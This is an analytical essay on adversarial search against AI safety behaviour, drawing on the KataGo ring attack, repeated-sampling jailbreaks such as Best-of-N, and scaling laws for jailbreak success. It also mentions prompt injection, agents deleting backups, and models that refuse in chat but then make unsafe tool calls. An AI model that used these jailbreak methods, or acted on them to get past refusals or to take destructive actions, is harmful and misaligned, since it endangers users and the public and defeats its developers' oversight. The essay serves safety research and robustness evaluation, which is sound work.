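# Adversarial search and the uneven effect of narrowness on safe and harmful AI behavior

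## Why narrowness may not cut evenly

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then reward some answers and penalize others until the model helps with most requests, refuses dangerous ones and mostly tells the truth. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the model reads to what it does next. Its behavior depends on the wording and language of a request, the earlier conversation and the available tools. A model may refuse a direct request to explain how to make a nerve agent but comply when the same request appears inside a long piece of fiction. Another model may write sound code for thousands of people and then damage one person's files because of an odd feature of that person's project.

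Both are narrow dispositions, which are tendencies that show only in some contexts. A trigger is the feature of a context that sets off a narrow disposition. A safety behavior is something a model does that prevents harm, such as refusing a dangerous request or answering honestly. A lapse is a context in which the safety behavior fails to appear. A harmful tendency is a model's disposition to do harm that its user did not ask for.

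Researchers disagree about how reassuring narrowness is. Some expect harmful tendencies to stay confined to a narrow range of inputs and so seldom appear. Others reply that refusals and honesty come from the same training and must be just as narrow. A further argument is that even if both are equally narrow, they are not equally dangerous, because attackers search for inputs on which safe behavior fails, while ordinary users, who only want to get something done, may rarely trigger a harmful tendency.

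### Policies as bundles of habits

The expectation that harmful tendencies stay local is based on how reinforcement learning works. This stage of training makes rewarded behavior more likely by strengthening the computations that led to the reward in the situation where it came. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for grabbing trash when trash is near. Training strengthens the circuits that lead to grabbing in that situation. The resulting motivation need not be a coherent long-term goal.

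Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on the same idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person seeing a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to that moment are strengthened. This forms a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the account to artificial networks too, where a reinforced shard is more likely to activate again on similar inputs. The introduction to an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) raised the question of whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

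Psychologists have long studied the human version. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) reviewed evidence that context can trigger a habit directly, with no goal in between. In Dickinson's 1985 experiment, rats trained extensively to press a lever for food kept pressing it when they no longer valued the food. People with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it regardless of how they described their reasons. Wood and colleagues also point out that a habit can serve a goal without depending on it. Someone who puts on a seatbelt out of habit is safer without having to think about safety.

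If harmful behavior in AI is like this, a model that schemes in one setting has no lasting plan to carry into the next. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay skeptical of predictions of disaster, makes this argument more carefully. Stories in which an AI deceives its developers and later seizes power depend on the assumption that training produces preferences that stay the same across contexts and extend beyond the task at hand. The essay finds no good argument for that assumption. A capable system could take on a goal from each prompt, adapt to obstacles while pursuing it, and drop it when the task ends.

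The essay imagines a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever. If it starts six steps away, it will probably walk six, because it is after the food and not just repeating a movement. Similarly, a disposition can appear in only a few situations and still be carried out competently in them. Narrowness therefore reduces the number of occasions for harm without making the harm on any given occasion less severe.

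More direct evidence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They posed each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance is the error that comes from scatter around that average. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would err mainly through bias. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, variance made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to occasionally cause something like industrial accidents, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

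This supports the optimists, though less than it may seem to. The measure depends on which questions are in the test. A harmful tendency with a rare trigger would show up as nearly pure bias when the trigger is present and not at all otherwise, so a benchmark without the trigger would miss it. Scatter also lets an attacker get a bad answer by asking repeatedly, just as it lets an honest user replace one.

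Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue from everyday experience. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting against humanity. Barnett and colleagues grant that models behave strangely when given jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. They think this reveals little about future superintelligent systems, because they see no reason to expect anyone to choose those systems' inputs adversarially.

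### Refusals are local too

If training produces habits, it produces good and bad ones in the same way. A refusal learned in chat would then be reliable in chat but perhaps absent in an unfamiliar setting, just as someone who buckles up by habit in their usual car might forget to in a vehicle where the belt is in a different place.

Recent experiments support this for the step from conversation to action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how models respond to unsafe requests in chat with what they do when they can call tools (outside programs that carry out actions). Across 2,304 prompts, a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals weakened while the model was choosing an action.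 Restoring that signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain the gap. With tools present, models still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but the step from that information to a refusal followed a different threshold and was easier to disturb. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. So a model can detect harm across a wide range of contexts and still refuse in only some of them, which fits the habit picture uncomfortably well.

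The degree of locality varies between models, however. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added four different prefixes, of the kind a real user might write, to the start of 50 cybersecurity tasks. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and a recent DeepSeek model hardly changed, while those of some other models did. Refusals that stay the same whatever users say about themselves are less local than one would expect from the habit picture. Still, four prefixes written in advance are a much weaker test than an opponent who writes a fifth after seeing how the first four did.

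The reply to the optimists is at least partly right, but by itself it shows only that good and bad behavior both depend on context. It doesn't settle whether the danger is symmetric too.

### Who supplies the inputs

In ordinary use, people send inputs to get something done, not to find failures. Adversarial search means choosing inputs to cause a failure, learning from each attempt, and reusing what works.

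Computer security experts have known about this difference for decades. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), the security expert Bruce Schneier described the milder case as "Murphy's computer", on which a reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gave the harsher case its name. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers verify each other's identity. People often get these protocols wrong, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages, because an opponent on the network can alter messages at will. The designer is in effect programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

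One of their cases, a fraud against a large British bank, has all the features that distinguish adversarial search. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframe was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but didn't link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money.

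The criminal's first advantage was that he could choose the inputs. Honest customers might never have presented a card like his, so the bank could not have learned of the flaw from a record of smooth operation. He also got feedback, because the machine either paid out or did not. An attacker gets more feedback from a language model, because a partial answer or a hesitant refusal shows what to try next. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused complied more often as a persistent simulated user kept going. Finally, others could reuse the trick. The criminal taught it to people who needed no talent for finding flaws, and the fraud led to at least two trials before the bank moved to fully online processing.

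Search can be slow. Anderson and Needham report that the flaw in one well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years. A flaw in another protocol, which Needham had helped design, took seventeen years to find. An attacker could exploit it in the same way that an amateur can hold their own against two grandmasters at postal chess, by playing both at once and passing each one's moves to the other. A flaw can therefore survive years of expert scrutiny. The advantage of search depends on how many people are looking and how easily they can try things, and language models are easy to try.

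Suppose a lapse and a harmful tendency each appear on the same small share of inputs in ordinary use, and would do equal damage when they appear. The claim is that the lapse will cause more harm, because adversarial search will trigger it more often, while only ordinary use triggers the tendency. Barnett and colleagues already accept half of this argument when they set jailbreaks aside as unrepresentative. If behavior under selected inputs is a poor guide to behavior under ordinary ones, then good behavior under ordinary inputs is an equally poor guide to how a refusal will hold up against someone who selects inputs.

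There are also serious arguments for the opposite claim, that narrow harmful tendencies are at least as dangerous. Models are used so much that even very rare triggers come up. Attackers who share a working jailbreak often reveal it to the developer too, who can then train against it, but no similar group is searching for the triggers of harmful tendencies. Developers do search for them, but with poorer feedback, because a tester may not know which harm to look for, while an attacker knows what success looks like. AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools, may also end up in unusual contexts on their own. Some optimists respond that values tied to context need not withstand search as long as the model does not look for the inputs that break them.

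### The arithmetic of rare failures

How far rarity protects anyone depends on the number of inputs. Let *q* be the probability that a single input produces some failure. The probability that it does not is 1 − *q*. If the inputs are independent, the probability that *n* of them all pass without the failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

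The expected number of failures is simply *nq*, and when *nq* is far below one the two figures are almost the same.

Take a failure with *q* of 1 in 100 million. A developer who tests the model on 10,000 ordinary inputs before release has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of seeing it. Even odds would require some 69 million test inputs. Then the model goes into service and receives a billion inputs a day. The failure now happens about ten times daily, and a day without it would come along roughly once in 22,000 days. A clean test was therefore almost certain, and so was the failure. (Forecasting such failures from smaller samples is possible, within limits.)

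Suppose an attacker wants one particular dangerous answer, and each variation on the request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success passes one half after about 693 tries and 95% after about 3,000. A patient person could make 693 tries by hand, and a program could make them in an hour or so.

The two examples use different values of *q* because the inputs are chosen differently. A failure rate depends on both the model and the inputs it receives. If the attacker drew inputs at random from ordinary use and succeeded 1 time in 100 million, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once would take about 69 million tries. In the example, choosing inputs carefully cuts the number of tries by a factor of 100,000.

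The formula leaves out feedback and reuse. It assumes every try has the same odds, but an attacker who learns does better on later tries than on early ones. It can also overestimate success, because some requests may resist every variation, in which case success levels off as attempts accumulate. Reuse changes the result more. Once a jailbreak works dependably, the next person who wants the same answer copies it and needs perhaps one try. If 10,000 people copy it, the 693 tries needed to find it average less than a tenth of a try per person.

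Independence is doubtful for ordinary use as well. When many people ask about the same news story, or a company runs thousands of copies of one agent on the same kind of task, similar contexts arrive together. A trigger among them will produce a cluster of failures, whereas the formula predicts failures spread evenly over time. A thousand failures in one afternoon are a different problem from ten a day, even if the long-run average is the same.

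### When a lapse is a harmful behavior

Suppose a model refuses to help with weapons except when the request is written as a legal deposition. One can equally well describe this as a safety behavior with a lapse or as a harmful behavior triggered by the deposition format. Both descriptions fit the same model and outputs, and nothing in the network need correspond to the choice between them. It therefore makes no sense to call the safety behavior fragile and the harmful behavior rare as if they were two different patterns of behavior.

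A refusal that holds in 999 of 1,000 contexts is broad by everyday standards but narrow for an attacker's purposes, because the attacker needs only the one context where it fails. To withstand search, a safety behavior has to hold nearly everywhere an attacker can reach, while a harmful behavior has to appear only once to do damage. Much of the asymmetry comes from this difference and would remain even if training treated good and bad behavior exactly alike.

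The remaining distinction is whether the user wants the harm and who, if anyone, searched for the context that led to it. In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer and does the searching. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The user may only want a summary of the day's email, and the third party has done the searching. When an agent deletes a company's backups while fixing a bug, and no one has planted anything, nobody wanted the harm or searched for the context. Only this last case is a harmful tendency under ordinary use. A user who wants a dangerous answer but asks for it once, plainly, meets the refusal in the form that developers have trained and tested most.

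Honesty fits this scheme less neatly than refusal does. A user who presses a model to agree with a mistaken belief is in a sense steering it toward a lapse in honesty, but may sincerely want the truth and be harmed by not getting it. Such a user can rephrase and insist, which gives them some of the advantages of search even though they aren't trying to find a failure.

Expected harm is the number of hits multiplied by their average severity, and severity can outweigh frequency. Ten insulting replies a day, spread over a billion conversations, matter less than one agent that wipes a hospital's records once in a decade. The choice of inputs affects severity as well as frequency, because an attacker can pick the most dangerous request on which the model will lapse. The harm then depends on what the attacker can do with the answer. In ordinary use nobody picks inputs this way, and most hits would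 fall on tasks where little is at stake. This no longer holds if the trigger is itself a sign of high stakes. A tendency that shows only when an agent has administrator rights would be very rare across all inputs, but every hit would occur where the agent can do the most damage.

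## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

In the board game Go, a single flaw can make little difference in ordinary play but decide almost every game once someone searches for it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

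The flaw is in KataGo, the strongest Go program with publicly available code. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026. A neural network takes in a board position and estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the resulting positions, which gives a better estimate than the network's first. KataGo plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Wu named the program after *kata*, the martial arts sequences that people practice without an opponent.

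By mid-2026, KataGo's public training run had produced more than 95 million games. That July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favor (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that the handicap is worth about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

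### Training an attacker on one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to look at its weights. The new program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. The new program learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

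The adversary started from random weights, which made it more likely to find weaknesses in KataGo than to become another strong Go player. A random player would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it won.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing while it was behind on points. Its training used 0.13% of the compute that had gone into training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test. They then repeated the training against the patched program.

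The second attacker was much harder to stop. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits, or steps of search, per move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Training the attacker took a little under 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and amateurs beat the attacker, so skill at Go can't be a single scale. The attacker wins by steering KataGo into one particular mistake, and it plays badly against anyone who doesn't make that mistake.

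The result separates two measures of performance that are easy to confuse. Let *w*(π) be KataGo's chance of winning an even game against an opponent π. Its average-case performance is the mean of *w*(π) over the opponents it ordinarily meets. Its worst-case performance is

min *w*(π), taken over all possible opponents π

A program's win rate against any one opponent is an upper bound on this minimum. A perfect player who alternated between black and white would win at least half of its games against anyone, so its minimum would be 50%. KataGo's average win rate against humans is close to 100%, but its minimum at 4,096 visits is at most 2.7%, which nobody could have predicted from that average.

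More search made the Go program harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games when the program used a million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### The group that loops back on itself

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Wang and colleagues found that for most of a game like this, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

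Wu, who writes as lightvector on a Go forum, offered an explanation there in *Ars Technica article about go*. The network may learn to count a group's liberties by starting somewhere on the group and moving along it in every direction until it reaches the ends. Because a ring has no ends, the count keeps going around and adds the same liberties two, three or four times, so a ring that is nearly dead looks perfectly safe. Wu called this explanation an oversimplification, and in the 2026 interview he said people are still not entirely sure why networks make the mistake.

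According to the same post, the naive way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and in many of the remaining cases the group survives despite the mistake. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings. Professional games contain so few examples that it is hard to collect enough to train on.

Wu's figure is a developer's estimate, not a count of games. But even if a misjudged ring decided as many as one ordinary game in 1,000, the attacker would have made the failure nearly a thousand times more common without changing KataGo.

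Enthusiasts and professionals have played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. It wasn't a complete surprise to developers, because Wu had tested other Go programs a couple of years earlier and found that they had trouble with looped groups too. The new development was an opponent that steered the game toward such groups.

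The attack was also easy to pass on, as the bank card fraud had been. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough to make a human professional practically certain to beat any opponent. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a handicap in his own favor against KataGo, though he was playing a newer version at normal Go.

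Other people have since used rings to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The computer attacker did less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these win rates are surprising for a player that amateurs can beat.

### Three attempts at a defense

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defenses and found attacks that beat all of them. Go should be a good setting for building a defense, because the program is already far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well. The ring attack is also simple enough that people can tell a novice how to avoid it.

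Wu had already begun the first defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute used for the defense. Its win rate went back up to 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy.

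Wu added positions from newer attacks to KataGo's training data in February 2024. The researchers trained another attacker, which favored a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

They also found a "gift" attack that does not involve rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although it held up less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

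For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against, and it kept its defenses against earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly the attackers played.

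After the ninth round, one more round of training for the attacker produced a variant that won 90% of games, and still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo, which is closer to a real outsider's situation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defense therefore helped against this kind of attacker, since search at 4,096 visits now stopped it almost completely, whereas the undefended KataGo lost to its attacker at that setting.

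All of these attackers used rings, which varied in size, position, and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo's training carried over poorly from one variant to the next.

The compute figures are less one-sided than the win rates. The final attacker used 26% as much compute as training the defended KataGo, and the separate attacker used under 5%, but most of KataGo's training compute had gone into learning Go. Within the arms race itself, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against known ones. The defender needs attacks to train against, so it has to do this search too, and it has to find what an outsider might find before the outsider does.

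The third defense replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points, and this seemed a plausible reason why it failed to track a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program around a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

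This rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may never explore positions that both sides misjudge.

### Newer networks

A different mixture of the two architectures has done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on a million human games. The network played the original ring attacker 30 times from each of 24 fixed openings, all with a ring already on the board. The attacker succeeded in 23.91% of games, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network trained in the same way.

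The improvement is large and came without special training on rings, but the attacker had not trained against the new network. KataGo's first defense did better on the same kind of test, reducing the original attack's success rate to zero, before a retrained attacker beat it. It is unknown whether the mixed network would hold up longer against a retrained attacker.

KataGo has also moved to transformers. In August 2026 AI Sensei, a Go analysis company, reported that KataGo's new transformer networks made its analysis significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those gains are in ordinary play, where the vision transformer had also done well. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the KataGo of late 2026.

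Wu said in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the formerly troublesome positions correctly, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved". Groups can differ in their liberties, their internal spaces and their connections to other fights, which creates more combinations than anyone can write examples for, so the network will still fail on some of them.

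A more hopeful finding from Wang and colleagues is that retraining their attacker against a patched KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate than attacking the unpatched version had. They suggested that with far more of the training used to patch KataGo, an attack might take too much compute to find. This would leave the flaw in place but protect the program from most people, which is good enough for many purposes.

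### How far Go resembles a language model

A Go program always has an opponent, and the opponent always learns who won, so Go is a better model of jailbreaking than of everyday use. Yet KataGo's human opponents were also trying to win, and they didn't find the ring because they were playing good Go, which seldom leads to it. Testing a system against motivated people who attack it in conventional ways may therefore reveal little about how it would fare against someone willing to play badly on purpose.

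The attackers in these experiments had unusual advantages, because their target never changed during an attack and they could play as many games against it as their hardware allowed. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for users probing the model and update it during an attack. Tseng and colleagues propose similar defenses for Go, which would adjust the program while an attacker is still learning. But someone writing a prompt has far more options than a Go player, who can choose from at most 361 points on each turn.

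KataGo's failure is also one of skill. It is trained to win, and it loses because it misjudges a position. It has no safety behavior that could lapse, and losing a game does no harm that would count as a harmful tendency. Better judgment would fix KataGo's failure, but it might not help a model that describes a nerve agent inside a story, because that model may already understand what it is describing. The Go results support the claim about who chooses the inputs unusually well, because the flaw stays the same while only the opponent changes. They don't show how often refusals lapse or how often ordinary users would set off a harmful tendency.

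These results also don't imply that every disposition gives way under search. Amateurs beat the ring attacker, and people usually understand looped groups after a few examples. None of the defended programs reached that standard. Wu thinks the networks rely on seeing enough cases across enough variations, while a person picks up the concept. If a model could learn a refusal the way people learn about looped groups, it might withstand variants its developers had never seen.

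## Repeated attempts against a model's refusals

The attackers that beat KataGo learned from the games they played. An attacker can also get past a language model's refusal without learning anything, by repeating the request. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and fully answer it the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given input shows a particular behavior, which here is compliance with a harmful request. A single refusal provides little information about how large that chance is.

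In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, an old model from Meta. The model complied with none of them. When they sent each request 100 times with identical wording, a second language model judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

### Ten thousand versions of one request

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to fulfill within a stated number of attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this rate for a method now called Best-of-N sampling. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and randomly changed the form of each one while keeping it readable. They sent up to 10,000 versions of each request and stopped at the first harmful answer. A failed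 attempt did not affect the next one.

Within 10,000 attempts, the method succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, and with 41% when given 100 altered versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% on one plain attempt to 50% after 10,000 altered ones. A run limited to 100 attempts on GPT-4o succeeded on 50% of the requests and cost about $9. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Hughes and colleagues add that reasoning models like o1 are similarly vulnerable. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

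Across 500 attempts on three leading models, the random changes raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating the request unchanged. But the researchers found no pattern in which changes worked, and successful text prompts worked only about 30% of the time when sent again. Attackers therefore have less to pass on than in the bank card fraud, because someone who copies a successful prompt may still need several tries.

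Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete, and they read every flagged answer themselves. Without that check, a judge's mistakes accumulate as the number of attempts grows. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one if it sees 100 of them. In the Llama 2 experiment, a cruder test that only checked for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, twice the other judge's figure, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

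### Why the average follows a power law

Let *p* be the chance that one randomly altered version of a particular request succeeds. The probability that *N* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. If *p* is 5%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is less than 1%.

The measured success rates grew much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that they roughly followed a power law,

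−log(attack success rate) ≈ *a*·*N*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that have held out so far. Under a power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always cuts that share by the same factor. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

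Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can hold at once. They confirmed that the failure rate on each request shrinks exponentially. But requests differ widely in *p*, and an average of many exponentials with different rates need not be exponential.

To see this, suppose *p* varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is

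*f*(*p*) = *p*^(α−1)·(1 − *p*)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)! for whole *n*. When α is below 1, the density piles up near *p* = 0. The average chance of failing *N* times is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᴺ *f*(*p*) d*p* = B(α, β+*N*) / B(α, β)

because the extra factor (1 − *p*)ᴺ only turns β into β + *N* inside the integral. Writing out both B terms and canceling Γ(α) gives

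[Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+*N*)/Γ(α+β+*N*)]

When *N* is large, adding 1 to the argument of Γ multiplies its value by about *N*, and adding α multiplies it by about *N*^α. The second bracket is therefore close to *N*^(−α), so

success after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·*N*^(−α)

If α = 0.5 and β = 10, the average *p* is α/(α+β), or about 4.8%, and Γ(10.5)/Γ(10) is about 3.12. After 100 attempts, the approximation gives 1 − 3.12/√100, or 69%, and the exact formula gives 70%. The table compares the exact results with a case where every request has the same *p* of 4.8%.

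| Attempts | Success if *p* varies | Success if every *p* is 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 30% | 39% |
| 100 | 70% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 97% | over 99.9% |

The two cases look identical on the first attempt. They diverge because the model complies early with requests that have a high *p*, leaving those with *p* near zero. After *N* attempts, the model has complied with most requests whose *p* is well above 1/*N* and few whose *p* is well below it. In the example, 34% of requests have a *p* below 1 in 100 and 3.5% have one below 1 in 10,000, close to the 30% and 3% still refused after 100 and 10,000 attempts. Near zero, the density of *p* is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so the share of requests with *p* below 1/*N* is proportional to *N*^(−α), which is the power law.

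Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a concentration of *p* near zero is necessary for a power law as well as sufficient. Llama 3 8B, a small model on which every request succeeded within the attempt budget, lacked this concentration, and its success rate rose faster than any power law. The variation in *p* also seems to come partly from the requests. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8.

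A success rate per attempt can therefore be badly misleading. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested one defense that stopped 99.8% of attempts and another that stopped 95.6%. Within 100 attempts per request, the first failed on 12 of 100 requests and the second on 10. If the second defense's failures had been spread evenly across requests, it would have failed on about 99. The outcome depended more on how many requests had some weakness than on how often attempts succeeded on average.

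None of this shows which requests the model keeps refusing after repeated attempts. A developer would want the most dangerous requests to have the smallest *p*, but an overall success rate of 70% is possible whether they have the smallest or the largest.

### Predicting large budgets from small tests

Testing thousands of requests 10,000 times each takes a lot of compute, so a developer would like to run 100 attempts per request and calculate the rest. Estimating each request's *p* from its share of successes and putting that into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ gives wrong results for the requests that matter most when *N* is large. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, so its predicted chance of success stays at zero for any *N*, although its true *p* might be 1 in 300.

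Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER that avoids this. It finds the Beta distribution that best explains the success counts for all requests together, and so infers how many of the zeros are probably small positive numbers. It then extends the measured success rate at *n* attempts to a larger number *N*:

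success(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − success(*n*)]·(*n*/*N*)^α

In the example above, a success rate of 70% after 100 attempts rises to 97% after 10,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. When the attack made random changes to the form of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate under one judge was 93%. SABER predicted 89% and the obvious method predicted 77%.

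The method also works backwards, from a target success rate to the number of attempts. For one small Llama model it predicted that 466 attempts per request would break 95% of requests, and the measured number was 484. The exponent α decides how quickly this number grows. With α at 0.5, halving the share of requests that hold out takes four times as many attempts, and with α at 0.25 it takes sixteen times as many. (Feng and colleagues say in one passage that a small α means risk grows quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

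Which attack works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a request's form were less effective with one attempt than an attack using specially trained text, but more effective by the fifteenth. A developer who tests each request only once could therefore focus on the wrong weakness.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a true power law. Biroli's theory treats the spread of *p* across requests as approximately log-normal, whereas Feng and colleagues assumed a Beta distribution. The theory fitted data from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Under a log-normal distribution, fewer requests have a *p* extremely close to zero, so the exponent slowly rises with *N* and the last refused requests succeed after fewer attempts than a power law predicts. A developer relying on a power-law forecast would then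 underestimate the risk. Some earlier results fit this theory. Hughes and colleagues saw signs of faster growth on GPT-4o, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

### When growth becomes exponential

The power law depends on some requests having a *p* arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what happens when an attacker removes them. Halder and Pehlevan are at Harvard, and Banerjee is at MIT and Harvard. In their analysis, the share of requests that hold out after *N* attempts is approximately

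*C*·e^(−μ*N*)·*N*^(−ν)

Here e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe answer that any request can approach. If some requests have a chance of an unsafe answer arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law. If every request has at least some minimum chance of an unsafe answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

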